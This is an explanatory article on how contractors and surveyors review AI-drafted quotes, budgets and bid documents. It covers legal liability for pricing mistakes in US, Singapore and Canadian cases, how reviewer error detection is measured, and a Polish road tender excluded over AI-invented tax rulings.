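# Human review of AI-drafted quotes, budgets and other professional documents in construction and regulated trades

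## How quotes and budgets are made, and where AI and the reviewer come in

Human review of AI-drafted documents is the check that a contractor, surveyor, engineer or other professional makes before issuing a document that software has partly or wholly prepared. In construction, most of these documents are quotes, estimates and budgets. Software now measures drawings, suggests prices, sorts costs into categories and writes the covering text. The person or firm that issues the document is generally still legally responsible for its contents, and some professional bodies set rules for how to check it. Researchers test whether the checking works by counting the errors that reviewers find and miss.

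### From drawings to a signed quote

An invented example shows the steps. A homeowner wants a one-room extension, 20 feet by 12, with a flat roof, two windows and a patio door. An architect draws a plan, a cross-section and a schedule of doors and windows, and the homeowner sends these to a small contractor. Flooring and heating are not part of the job.

The contractor's estimator begins with the takeoff, the list of materials and quantities measured from the drawings. One long side of the room is the existing house, so the new walls run 20 + 12 + 12 = 44 feet. At 9 feet high they cover 396 square feet. The patio door takes up 42 square feet and the windows 24, leaving 330 square feet of wall to build. The arithmetic is easy, but the length comes from the plan, the height from the cross-section and the openings from the schedule, and the estimator has to make sure all three agree. *Handoff-H1*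 (2026), a paper on a commercial takeoff system, describes the work as a chain of reading, reconciling and applying. Each drawing set in its tests yields between 69 and 166 line items across nine trades.

The estimator then prices the work by multiplying each quantity by a unit price, taken from suppliers' lists, subcontractors' offers and the firm's own past jobs. Each row is called a line item. The estimator or a bookkeeper gives it a cost code, which identifies the category under which the firm tracks the expense. Many North American firms use MasterFormat, a numbered list of work categories in which concrete is 03 and finishes are 09. A wrong code doesn't change the total, but it makes the subtotals wrong, so they can't be reliably compared between trades or with earlier jobs.

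| Line | Item | Quantity | Unit price | Total | Cost code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concrete footings | 44 ft | $60 | $2,640 | 03 Concrete |
| 2 | Concrete floor slab | 240 sq ft | $9 | $2,160 | 03 Concrete |
| 3 | Framed exterior walls | 330 sq ft | $22 | $7,260 | 06 Wood |
| 4 | Roof framing | 240 sq ft | $14 | $3,360 | 06 Wood |
| 5 | Roof covering | 240 sq ft | $8 | $1,920 | 07 Moisture protection |
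| 6 | Windows | 2 | $750 | $1,500 | 08 Openings |
| 7 | Patio door | 1 | $2,400 | $2,400 | 08 Openings |
| 8 | Drywall, new walls and ceiling | 570 sq ft | $4 | $2,280 | 09 Finishes |
| 9 | Paint, new walls and ceiling | 570 sq ft | $2 | $1,140 | 09 Finishes |
| 10 | Electrical work | 1 | $2,600 | $2,600 | 26 Electrical |

The ten lines come to $27,260. The contractor adds 20 percent for overheads and profit, writes a paragraph on what the price includes and leaves out, and signs a quote for $32,712. In a small firm one person may do all of this.

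AI now does part of every step except the signature. For *How local contractors and construction companies are leaning into AI*, Marks (2026) interviewed painting, flooring and window firms in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. James Geisel, a project manager at the Philadelphia painting firm Hispanic Ventures, described uploading drawings to a platform that identifies walls and ceilings and calculates their areas. The software also recommends labor and material benchmarks from similar projects, and Microsoft Copilot turns the raw figures into a client report. The firm's estimators still make the judgments about labor pricing, logistics, risk and how competitive the bid should be. Geisel rates the software's quantities as very accurate, though this is his impression rather than a measurement.

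*Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Cost Estimation and Probabilistic Schedule Control* (2025), a case study of a mid-rise building in Texas, describes a language model trained to classify items from specifications and drawings by MasterFormat code. The system attaches a confidence score to each match so that an estimator can review it. The study reports that, at the full construction documents stage, the system cut estimating effort by about 43 percent compared with manual work.

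Linking these tools creates a risk that none of them has alone. Samsami points out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* that when several AI agents pass work along, nobody may be in a position to notice an early error that a later step treats as fact. Suppose the takeoff software fails to deduct the door and windows. The quote then lists 396 square feet of wall, which is 66 too many, and the drywall and paint are too high by the same amount because they use the same measurement. This adds 66 × ($22 + $4 + $2) = $1,848 to the price before the markup, and someone who checks only the multiplication will miss it because all ten lines are multiplied correctly.

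### How many construction firms use AI for this

In two surveys, roughly a quarter of responding US construction firms used AI in estimating. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association, polled 951 firms in November and December 2025. According to AGC's *Dampened Expectations*, 23 percent used AI for estimating, 20 percent for design or preconstruction and 45 percent for office work. The survey's headline figure, 61 percent, is harder to interpret because it combines firms that use AI with firms that only plan to invest more in it. ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors, surveyed more than 1,000 industry leaders for a 2026 report on commercial specialty trades. ForConstructionPros gives that survey's figures as 24 percent for cost estimating and 22 percent for bid management.

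The home-renovation platform Houzz found a much larger number when it surveyed 601 US construction and design businesses in June and July 2026. Builder, a trade magazine, reported that 87 percent of AI adopters use it for estimates and proposals. Roofing Contractor's *AI Use Jumps Among Construction Firms, Houzz Survey Finds* (2026) applies the 87 percent only to firms that use AI for project and client management. If estimates count as project management, the narrower base must be right, because only 59 percent of adopters use AI for project management. Since 52 percent of construction firms use AI, about 27 percent (0.52 × 0.59 × 0.87) would then use it for estimates or proposals, which is close to the results of the other two surveys.

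These samples probably overstate use in the trade as a whole. Only 17 percent of the AGC respondents had fewer than 20 employees, though most construction firms are that small. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that in early May 2026, 19.8 percent of all US businesses had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *AI in Home Building* (2025), from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), found that in July 2025 fewer than 5 percent of single-family builders used AI for anything beyond marketing and market analysis.

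Individual workers may be ahead of their firms in adopting AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, estimate that 43.5 percent of US construction workers used generative AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 37.4 percent a year earlier. The figure was 51.4 percent one quarter before, so short-term changes in the series deserve little weight.

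Outside the United States, the best recent figures come from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), the professional body for surveyors. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) draws on 1,883 responses from construction professionals worldwide. About two-thirds reported some use of AI, but 39 percent were still running early pilots. Regular use in specific processes rose from 12 to 19 percent in a year.

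Firms' controls have not kept pace with their use of AI. A survey of 125 US construction executives by the law firm Jones Walker found widespread use of AI, but gaps in written policies, contract protections, employee training and data security, according to Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* (2026).

### What each document commits its author to

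A quote is an offer to do defined work at a stated price. Once the homeowner accepts the $32,712 quote, the two sides normally have a contract, and the contractor must build the extension for that price unless the contract allows it to change.

An estimate is a forecast. If the contractor had looked at the garden and told the owner to expect about $30,000, that figure would not normally have bound either of them. A court decides whether a document is an estimate or a quote by looking at its wording and the circumstances, so a paper headed "estimate" that promises to complete listed work for a fixed sum may well count as a quote. Someone who prepares an estimate can also owe a duty of care, particularly a professional whom the client pays to prepare it.

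Clients use a budget to decide whether to build and what to have designed. It often comes from a surveyor, architect or engineer who will not have to build for that price. A contractor who quotes too low usually absorbs the shortfall, but if an architect's budget is too low, the client may pay for drawings of a room that nobody will build for the money, and learn this only when the quotes arrive.

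### Who answers for a wrong document

*Building confidence in AI*, a May 2026 column in the British trade publication The Construction Index, warned that blaming the computer will be no defense in court. That is a journalist's opinion, but it fits the general law, under which a client or regulator can pursue the professional for breach of contract, for negligence or through professional discipline.

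A contract claim is the simplest route for a client who has accepted a quote. The client has to show only that the contractor promised a price and will not honor it, not that the contractor was careless. Many legal systems make an exception where the client knew, or plainly should have known, that the figure was a mistake. Contract law also covers paid advice, because an agreement to prepare a budget usually includes a promise, written or implied, to prepare it with reasonable care. Few agreements expressly address software errors. The construction lawyer Loring (2026) observes that most construction contracts do not anticipate the risks of AI tools, which leaves courts to apply the ordinary terms.

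To succeed in negligence, a client must show that the professional owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused a loss. The standard is the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of the profession, so a budget can prove badly wrong without being negligent if a competent surveyor working carefully would have reached the same figure. Where AI prepared the numbers, the question is whether a competent surveyor would have relied on them without further checks. Someone who never signed a contract with the professional, such as a lender who relied on the budget, can sometimes claim in negligence too.

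A licensing board or professional body can reprimand, fine, suspend or expel a member for how they worked, even if the document was correct and nobody lost money. The central idea in US engineering is responsible charge. According to Samsami, the model law for state licensing boards defines this as full professional knowledge of and control over the work, including the ability to answer questions about the decisions made. An engineer who cannot explain a figure that software produced may therefore be in breach, even though no rule mentions AI. A RICS standard on AI has applied to chartered surveyors since March 2026. Many building contractors belong to no professional body and answer only to the courts, though some US states license them too.

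### Four forms of human oversight

Strictly, "human in the loop" means that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect, though people use the phrase loosely. This kind of review is one of several arrangements in use.

Using AI as a tool within one's own work changes ordinary practice the least. For example, an estimator asks the AI for the wall area, compares it with the drawing and carries on building up the price. Because the estimator still works through the job, they have a fair chance of noticing an odd number.

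When each output is reviewed before release, the software produces the whole quote and a person approves, corrects or rejects it. Because the reviewer has not done the work, they have to reconstruct enough of it to judge the result. At one minute per item, reviewing the longest takeoff in *Handoff-H1*, which has 166 items, takes about two and three-quarter hours. Samsami argues that an oversight rule means little until the firm compares, in numbers, how much its reviewers can check with how much they must check.

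Firms that produce documents in bulk may check a random selection, called a dip sample, instead of every document. The RICS standard allows this for high-volume work, but the firm remains accountable for each output, as Sawhney, Storey and Bagust explain. Sampling is suited to finding faults that recur. If software mishandles one quote in five, a random sample of ten from a large batch has an 89 percent chance of including at least one bad quote (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). A sample of ten will almost certainly miss a single faulty quote among several hundred.

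Someone who monitors a system watches its results over time and steps in when they drift, without approving individual documents. For example, they might compare quoted with actual costs each month. This can reveal that the software underprices roofs, but only after the firm has signed contracts at the wrong price.

### Automation bias

All four arrangements depend on the person being willing to doubt the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with too little checking. Samsami traces four decades of research on this bias, much of it from safety-critical and clinical work, and notes that the effect grows when checking takes effort. Checking a takeoff takes effort because it means going back to the drawings. In the RICS survey, one respondent worried that newly qualified colleagues were already using AI and "blindly trusting it". One comment cannot show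 how common this is, but recent graduates have the least experience to test a figure against.

The bias takes two forms, which psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong suggestion, such as a wall area of 396 square feet that doesn't subtract the door and two windows shown in the drawings in the same folder.

Errors of omission happen when a reviewer misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Suppose the architect's cross-section shows insulation in the walls and roof, but the ten-line quote leaves it out. If the software highlights doubtful rows in yellow and the reviewer checks only those, the reviewer will miss the omission, and the contractor will end up supplying the insulation unpaid or arguing about it. Confidence scores like those in the Texas study help reviewers find weak matches, but they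 don't reveal missing lines because only lines already in the quote have scores.

### Measuring what a reviewer catches

A manager or researcher can test a reviewer by planting errors in a document and counting how many the reviewer catches. Say a manager alters four lines of the extension quote and leaves the other six correct. The wall area becomes 396 square feet, the window count becomes three, the patio door costs $240 instead of $2,400, and the footings are given the code for finishes. The reviewer marks the walls, windows and door as wrong but misses the code, and also objects to the price of the floor slab, which was correct.

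The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, here three out of four, or 75 percent. The slab is a false alarm, a correct line marked as wrong. With one false alarm among six correct lines, the false alarm rate is about 17 percent. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, because a reviewer who marked all ten lines as wrong would detect every error but also raise six false alarms.

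A detection rate also counts all errors equally. The reviewer missed the error in the footings' code, which does not affect the total. If the reviewer had caught that error and missed the door error instead, the rate would still be 75 percent, but the contractor would be $2,160 short. The missing insulation would not count toward the rate, because this manager planted errors only in existing lines.

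False alarms matter more as documents get longer. If a reviewer with the same rates checks a 166-line takeoff containing ten errors, the reviewer finds seven or eight of them but also flags 26 correct lines as wrong. Somebody then has to reopen the drawings to confirm that each of those 26 lines is correct.

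## A contractor bound by a price the software got wrong

Suppose a roofing contractor uses takeoff software to price a new roof for a small building. Seen from above, the building covers 2,000 square feet, and the software enters that figure as the area of the roof. But the roof slopes at a pitch of 8 in 12, meaning that it rises 8 inches for every 12 inches of horizontal distance. Its surface is therefore larger than its footprint:

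2,000 × √(1 + (8/12)²) ≈ 2,404 square feet

The contractor charges $8 per square foot for labor, materials and profit. The quote should be $19,232, but it goes out at $16,000, which is $3,232 (about 17 percent) too low. Whether the contractor has to do the work at that price depends mainly on when they notice the error and who has relied on the figure by then.

### Before the client accepts

With a private client, a contractor who finds the error early loses almost nothing. Under US law, a person can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it. A roofer who spots the missing 404 square feet before the homeowner replies can cancel the quote and send a new one without giving a reason.

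The rules are stricter for public work. A public authority invites competing bids and opens them together, after which a bidder normally can't withdraw. Bidders also post a bid bond, a guarantee the authority can claim if the winner refuses to sign the contract. A bidder who finds a mistake after the opening therefore needs a legal ground to withdraw.

The California Supreme Court set out that ground in *M. F. Kemper Const. Co. v. City of L. A.* (1951), in an opinion by Gibson. Kemper had bid on the piping for a sewer project. Three men priced more than a thousand items, working until two in the morning on the day the bids were opened. As they copied their figures onto a final sheet, they left out one item worth $301,769. Kemper's bid came to $780,305, and the next lowest was $1,049,592. The company noticed the error within hours, told the city and withdrew its bid two days later, but the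 city accepted it anyway.

The court released Kemper from its bid. Under its test, a bidder can cancel for a mistake of fact if the mistake is material and did not come from neglect of a legal duty, enforcing the price would be unconscionable, and cancelling can put the other side back where it was. The bidder must also give prompt notice. Ordinary carelessness does not necessarily rule out relief, because even reasonably cautious people sometimes leave out an item when they are tired.

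Under the city's bid form, bidders "will not be released on account of errors". Gibson read this as covering errors of judgment, such as underestimating the cost of labor, but not slips in copying or adding figures. A bidder who accidentally leaves out a line would be held to a deal they never intended, unlike one who misjudges labor costs.

Justice Carter dissented, arguing that the bid already bound Kemper when the city opened it, and that the city could not have known about the mistake then. Carter also warned that a bidder who regrets a low price could invent such a mistake, because almost all the proof is in the bidder's hands. That concern is somewhat weaker in Kemper's case, because by its own figures the bid would have been $1,082,074 with the missing item included, and would not have been the lowest.

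Nine years later the same court went further in *Elsinore Union etc. Sch. Dist. v. Kastorff* (1960). Kastorff, a builder, had left the plumbing out of an $89,994 bid for school additions. Because the bid was so low, the school board asked him whether the figures were right. He checked with an assistant, without the worksheets to hand, and said they were. The board voted to award him the contract that evening, and he found the error the next morning. The court still released him, partly because the bid form called for written notice of acceptance, which the board had not yet sent. Kastorff had received plumbing prices of $6,500 and $9,285, which are 7 and 10 percent of his bid, and the court considered the omission material at either price. The roofer's $3,232 is 20 percent of a $16,000 bid, so the error is unlikely to be too small to support the claim.

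### A clerical slip or a careless reading of the plans

If the building belongs to a California school district, the bidder must satisfy the California Legislature's *Public Contract Code section 5103*. The bidder must show a court that there was a mistake, that it made the bid materially different from what they intended, that it occurred "in filling out the bid", and that they gave detailed written notice within five working days of the bid opening. Errors of judgment do not qualify, nor does carelessness in inspecting the site or reading the plans or specifications. Under *Public Contract Code section 5101*, a bidder who sues to recover a forfeited sum and loses must pay the authority's costs, including a reasonable attorney's fee.

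The roofer can fairly argue that this was a slip in filling out the bid. They meant to charge $8 per square foot of roof, and nobody at the firm judged the roof to be 2,000 square feet. The software left out one multiplication, much as Kemper's staff left out one line. Courts have also treated failures in a bidder's own electronic files as clerical. Roads & Bridges' *Good at math?* describes *James Cape & Sons*, in which a contractor failed to enter a subcontractor's revised price in its master bid spreadsheet. The court compared this to transposing numbers and sided with the contractor.

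A wrong quantity can count as a mistake of fact too. In the California case *White v. Berenda Mesa Water Dist*, as summarized by Casebriefs, the contractor was wrong about how much hard rock the job involved. The court called this a mistake of both fact and judgment, and found the contractor's negligence ordinary rather than gross. The roofer could also argue that section 5103 rules out only *carelessness* in reading plans, and that someone who tested the software and spot-checked its output was not careless.

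The statute's wording favors the school district. The pitch was on the drawings, and if an employee had measured the footprint and ignored the pitch, most people would call that a careless reading of the plans. It's hard to see why the answer should change because the contractor gave the reading to software. Even if the roofer proves that they took care, the mistake must also have occurred in filling out the bid, and the roofer wrote the figure they meant to write, $16,000.

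The roofer also has a problem proving the mistake. Kemper and Kastorff could both produce a worksheet with the right figure. So could Olympus Painting Contractors, which bid $5,606,316 to repair and repaint a West Virginia bridge. As Loulakis and Cullinan explain in *Can owners hold contractors to their erroneous bids* (2026), the firm's owner had priced 177 feet of expansion joints at $9,340 per foot. An employee misread the handwritten 9 as a 5 and typed $5,340, which made the bid $708,000 too low.

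An appeal court ruled in February 2025 that the state must let a bidder withdraw if the bidder proves four things: an error, a material effect on the bid, no hardship to the public body beyond losing a low price, and unconscionability. It found the last three proved and sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the state acted arbitrarily in denying that there was any error. The employee in that case misread a document, as the software did with the roof. But that document was the firm's own note and showed what the firm had meant to bid, whereas the figure 2,404 appears nowhere in the roofer's file.

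On balance, the school district has the better argument under section 5103. The result would probably be different if the software had measured 2,404 square feet correctly and then entered 2,004 on the bid form, because that would be a copying error, which the takeoff would prove. A court has to decide which step went wrong, and it may matter very little whether a person or a program performed that step. Contractors therefore have a practical reason to save the software's intermediate output with each bid.

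Other states word this distinction differently. *Capital Construction Bids*, a page from New York's education department, reproduces that state's rule for public projects. The rule also separates clerical errors from errors of judgment, but it expressly covers substantial arithmetic errors and the unintentional omission of a substantial quantity. A roofer could describe the missing 404 square feet in those terms more easily than as a slip in filling out a form. But the time limit is shorter. The agency must learn of the mistake before it awards the contract or within three days of the bid opening, whichever comes first.

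### After the client accepts

Once a private client accepts the $16,000 quote, the roofer cannot simply cancel. Under Gibson's opinion, the roofer may still be able to get out of the contract if the client knew of the mistake or had reason to know. If two other roofers quoted $18,900 and $20,400, a price of $16,000 is 15 percent below the lower quote, and a homeowner could reasonably take it for a good deal. But if the software had dropped a digit and quoted $1,600, the homeowner could hardly claim to have believed it.

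It can be hard for a contractor to recover money by arguing that the buyer should have noticed a mistake in its bid. *Judge Says Feds Didn't Need To Catch Bidder's Cost Typo* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports on a December 2026 federal ruling involving a Colorado company that sought another $1.2 million for work on a trail project because of an alleged flipped figure in its bid. The judge denied the claim because the error was not obvious enough that the Federal Highway Administration should have caught it.

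Signing a contract after finding the error is the worst course. In a case recounted in Schauer's opinion, the contractor Lemoge Electric listed materials at $104.52 instead of $10,452 in a bid to San Mateo County. Lemoge told the county about the error, signed at the uncorrected price anyway, did the work and then sued to have the price corrected. It lost, although it could have withdrawn without liability before signing. Delay also hurts a roofer because cancellation depends on putting the client back where they were, which is difficult once the old roof has been torn off and thrown away.

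The wording of the quote can matter more than any of these doctrines. A contractor who quotes "New roof, $16,000" bears the risk of a wrong area. Quoting "New roof covering at $8 per square foot, measured on site" shifts that risk to the client, who then pays for 2,404 square feet. Many homeowners, however, will want a fixed total.

### After a main contractor relies on the price

Many roofers work as subcontractors, giving their price to a main contractor who adds it to a bid for the whole building. If the roofer finds the error the next morning, the main contractor may not have formally accepted the price, but its bid already includes the $16,000.

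Traynor's opinion in *Drennan v. Star Paving Co.* (1958) settled who bears this loss in California. Drennan, a main contractor, was bidding on a school and took between 50 and 75 subcontractors' prices by telephone on the last day. Star Paving offered to do the paving for $7,131.60, the lowest price, and Drennan used it in a winning bid of $317,385. When Drennan stopped at Star Paving's office the next morning, the firm's engineer immediately told him the price was a mistake, and the firm refused to do the work for less than $15,000. After months of looking, Drennan hired another company for $10,948.60 and sued Star Paving for the difference.

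Drennan won $3,817. There was no ordinary contract, so the court relied on a rule now known as promissory estoppel. A promise can bind the person who made it if they should have expected someone else to act on it, the other person did, and only enforcing the promise would avoid injustice. Star Paving wanted Drennan to use its price, and Drennan could not get out of the school bid. Kemper's case did not help Star Paving, because Los Angeles had learned of the error before it accepted, while Drennan committed to a price without knowing of any error. Traynor wrote that, between the two firms, the loss should fall on the one that caused it.

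The sums would be similar for the roofer. If the main contractor has to pay $19,500 to the next cheapest roofer, it can claim $3,500, slightly more than the $3,232 that the roofer would give up by doing the work at the mistaken price.

A subcontractor is not always bound by its bid. A main contractor who had reason to suspect the price can't rely on it. That did not help Star Paving, because the highest and lowest paving bids around Lancaster usually differed by 160 percent, and it would probably not help a subcontractor who priced a roof 17 percent too low. The main contractor also has to accept promptly, without reopening the bargaining. Justia's *Flintco Pacific v. TEC Mgmt. Consultants* (2016) summarizes a later California case in which the main contractor answered a glazing bid with documents that differed materially from it, and the trial court found for the glazing firm. Traynor said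 that the court would respect a bid that expressly reserved the right to withdraw before acceptance. He also explained that a rough figure was not a promise to rely on, discussing an earlier case from a lower appeal court in which the defendants had meant to give only "some kind of an idea to use".

A condition in the bid may not free a subcontractor from its price. In January 2026 a Washington appeal court held an electrical subcontractor to its price even though the bid required written acceptance within seven days, which never came. The court based the result on promissory estoppel (Birk, 2026, *McClure and Sons, Inc. v. Stetner Electric, Inc*). According to Mondaq's *Holding Subcontractors To Their Bid* (2026), the subcontractor sent several "final" bids within minutes, and the last, more than $100,000 higher, arrived 32 seconds after the main contractor's cutoff. The main contractor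 had already used an earlier, lower bid, and hiring a replacement cost it over $300,000 extra. AI makes it easier to revise a price in the last few minutes, but a correction is too late once the main contractor has submitted its bid.

A main contractor that learns of the error after winning the job but before signing its own contract may still be able to hold the subcontractor to its price. JLC's *How a Bidding Error Can Turn Into a Disaster* describes a case in which the subcontractor argued that the main contractor had known the figures were unreliable before signing. The lower court agreed, but the appeal court ruled for the main contractor.

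### How courts treat errors made by software

None of these decisions involved AI. In *AI Bidding Errors* (2025), Bell and Ferri, attorneys at the law firm Duane Morris, expect courts to handle AI errors much like other bidding mistakes, with contractors responsible for their software's errors as they are for those of their human estimators. *AI Is Already on Your Project* (2026), from the law firm Frantz Ward, likewise puts the risk of inaccurate output on whoever relied on AI to do their part of the contract.

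These are predictions, but they follow naturally from the older cases, which depend on what the bidder intended, what the other side knew and who relied on the price. The same reasoning also protects contractors. If AI errors are ordinary errors, a contractor whose software omits a line should get the same relief as Kemper. A later section discusses whether the contractor can then recover a loss from the software's supplier.

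No US court appears to have ruled yet on a bid that AI got wrong. The closest pending case is about a buyer's alleged use of AI. TRAX International sued in the Court of Federal Claims after losing a $450 million contract for support services at an Army missile range, Federal News Network reported in *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026). TRAX alleges that the Army's evaluators marked down its proposal because of an AI hallucination that nobody checked. The Government Accountability Office, which hears bid protests, had already agreed that the Army recorded a weakness in error, but found that the error did not affect TRAX's chances. The Army says that the official who made the final choice did not use AI. According to TRAX, the Army would not say whether the evaluation board did. In Poland, a contractor has already lost a road tender over unchecked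 AI text, as the next section describes.

Two decisions from outside the United States deal directly with automated prices and statements. In the first, Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but did not update its pricing program, which lost access to outside market data. As a result, the exchange's system automatically bought Ethereum for two customers at about 10 Bitcoin per unit, roughly 250 times the market price. The seller was a trading firm, B2C2, whose program used 10 Bitcoin as a fallback price when the exchange showed too few orders. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

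In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority, in a judgment by Menon, held that the trades were binding. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that mistake concerned the circumstances of the contract, not its terms. The majority also held that B2C2 had not exploited a mistake. Since no person took part in the trades, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when the program was written until the trades took place. The programmer had not set the fallback price to profit from other people's errors.

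The distinction between terms and circumstances would hurt the roofer. The $16,000 price is a term of the contract, and the roofer meant to offer it. The area may be only the reason for that price. Menon cites an English case in which one side miscalculated a settlement because it had the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The other side noticed and kept quiet, and the settlement still stood. On that reasoning, a client who noticed that the roofer's takeoff used the flat footprint might be able to say nothing and accept, unless the quote made the area a term. The Singapore court left open whether equity, its more flexible rules of fairness, could help in such a case.

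One judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and a court should ask what anyone learning of the trades would have thought. His disagreement with the majority would matter if a main contractor's software picked the cheapest roofing price without anyone looking at it. If that price were $1,600, Mance would ask whether a person who saw it would at once have recognized a fundamental error, and the roofer would probably get out of the contract. The majority would ask what the person who set up the software knew or should have known, which is harder to prove. Neither approach would help the roofer much if the price were $16,000. The majority also limited its analysis to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Many AI tools don't, so the rule for them remains unsettled even in Singapore.

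In the second decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and read in an answer from Air Canada's chatbot that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt believed the answer and booked, but another page on the airline's site ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. Rivers (2024) rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

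This small-claims ruling from British Columbia carries little weight as precedent, but its reasoning applies easily to a contractor whose website gives instant prices. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a careless statement on which someone reasonably relies and so loses money, so Moffatt did not have to prove that the chatbot's answer was a term of a contract. In both cases the firm whose system failed argued that it could disown the result, and lost that argument. A contractor who wants a chance to catch errors has to reserve it in advance, for example by stating that an online price is provisional until someone has measured the roof.

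### Written quotes in small licensed trades

Electricians, plumbers and roofers who work for homeowners must also follow consumer and licensing rules. California licenses these trades, and section 7159 of its Business and Professions Code governs most home improvement contracts. The contract must be in writing, state the price in dollars, and describe the work and significant materials. Both sides must sign it before work begins. A price change needs its own signed change order before the extra work starts, so a roofer who discovers the missing 404 square feet halfway through can't add them to the bill without one.

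Under section 649 of the German Civil Code, a contractor who gave only an estimate, without guaranteeing it, must tell the client promptly once a substantial overrun is likely. The client can then end the contract and pay only for the work done so far and for expenses not covered by that payment. The code doesn't set a percentage for a substantial overrun, but an increase from €16,000 to €19,232 could well count as one. Germany also generally requires electrical, plumbing and roofing businesses to be led by a master craftsman or someone with an equivalent qualification.

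Neither provision requires a person to review a price that AI has prepared. An electrician could sign a contract written entirely by software and still comply with section 7159, as long as it contained the required terms.

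## A Polish road tender lost over unchecked AI text

A contractor can lose a job over a false statement in the text that explains its price, whether or not the price is sound. In 2025 the Polish road contractor Exdrog offered the lowest price for maintaining a section of provincial roads, then defended it with tax rulings that no tax office had issued. Poland's National Appeals Chamber (Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza), which hears disputes over public tenders, ordered the roads authority to exclude the firm. Its judgment of October 17, 2025, *Wyrok* (2025), decided an appeal by a rival bidder, Mika (KIO 3342/25), and six related appeals.

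### A low price and 280 pages to justify it

The provincial roads authority in Kraków needed contractors to maintain Małopolska province's roads year-round from 2025 to 2028. It split the work into 33 parts and took bids until January 31, 2025. Exdrog bid about 15.5 million zloty (€3.66 million) for part 7, the disputed section, according to Notes from Poland, an English-language news site.

Polish authorities must ask a bidder to justify a suspiciously low price, and must reject the bid if the answer doesn't justify it. The authority wrote to Exdrog in late May to ask how it had calculated its prices and which rates of value-added tax (VAT) they included. Exdrog replied on May 30 with a 280-page explanation.

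The tax rates mattered because bidders quoted prices with VAT included. Some maintenance work qualifies for a reduced rate of 8 percent, while the standard rate is 23 percent. Suppose two firms each charge 100,000 zloty before tax to clear a road of snow. A bidder who applies the reduced rate quotes 108,000 zloty, and one who applies the standard rate quotes 123,000. The first bid is 12 percent lower, although both firms charge the same before tax. If the reduced rate is wrong, the authority must reject the bid for an error in calculating the price.

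To support its rates, Exdrog cited two official tax rulings, dated April 11, 2022 and December 21, 2023, giving reference numbers and quoting from both. In Poland, taxpayers can ask the tax authorities how the law applies to their situation, and the authorities publish their answers in a free online database with the names removed. Mika searched it and found 116 rulings from the first date and 146 from the second, but neither of the two Exdrog had quoted. Mika's lawyers also obtained a certificate from the national tax information service confirming that nobody had issued either ruling, as they recount in Lynx Legal's *Success before the National Appeals Chamber in the AI case* (2026).

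Even someone who had never heard of the database could have become suspicious. Mika pointed out that the 2022 "ruling" relied on an item number in the VAT law that had been out of date since 2020. The other "ruling" gave a product code for disinfection and pest control. Exdrog also cited a real judgment of Poland's Supreme Administrative Court, but it was about income tax for a sailor who worked as a seismic navigator on a research ship. The supposed rulings allowed a single 8 percent rate for an entire maintenance contract, whereas Exdrog had used two rates in its own bid.

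### Exclusion for misleading the authority

Polish procurement law lets an authority exclude a bidder that recklessly or negligently gives misleading information that could significantly affect the authority's decisions. The Chamber found that Exdrog's conduct met every part of this test.

Exdrog had denied that the information was false but offered no evidence. It did not deny using AI and argued that no rule prohibited it. The Chamber agreed that bidders may use AI but said they must supervise it with particular care. It made no difference whether the false rulings came from a person's mistake or from misuse of a program. A bidder can face the same consequences even if it did not know the software had invented something.

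This last point may explain an apparent contradiction in Exdrog's account. The company's president, Krystian Barczyk, denied knowingly using AI, according to Global Construction Review's *Contractor's road-job bid thrown out over AI hallucinations*. Perhaps an employee or outside adviser used it without telling him. The firm would still have been responsible, because it sent the document.

Exdrog also argued that the false passages were a tiny part of its explanation. They appeared on pages 28 to 30 of 280, about 1 percent of the document, so a reviewer could have read every other page perfectly and still missed them. The Chamber considered the information significant despite its length because it supported the VAT rates, and an authority must reject a bid with a wrong VAT rate.

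The Chamber never decided whether Exdrog's VAT rates were wrong. In one of the joined appeals, it told the authority to work out the correct rates itself. Exdrog's claim was misleading because it referred to official documents that did not exist, and it would have been misleading even if the rates were right. Someone checking an AI draft therefore has to check any evidence it cites as well as its conclusion.

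Mika also made the harsher allegation of serious professional misconduct, a ground meant for conduct that calls a firm's integrity into question, such as failing to perform a contract deliberately or through gross negligence. Mika argued that a company willing to send an authority unchecked AI text in place of expert tax advice could not be trusted. The Chamber dismissed this charge as going much too far, because the error most likely resulted from recklessness or negligence. Under the ruling, submitting unchecked AI text is carelessness, which is enough to lose a tender but does not by itself make a firm dishonest.

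The Chamber called for care and supervision but did not list any steps or say how much checking would have been enough. A bidder who had looked up the rulings and misread them would have had a better defense than Exdrog did. The minimum check in this case was to search a free database for two reference numbers, which would have exposed the problem.

### Rejection for an abnormally low price

Exdrog would have lost part 7 even without the invented rulings. On page 33 of its explanation, it said it had calculated labor costs at the 2025 legal minimum, which it gave as 28.10 zloty per hour. That was the minimum for the second half of 2024. The 2025 minimum was 30.50 zloty, so Exdrog's rate was about 8 percent too low.

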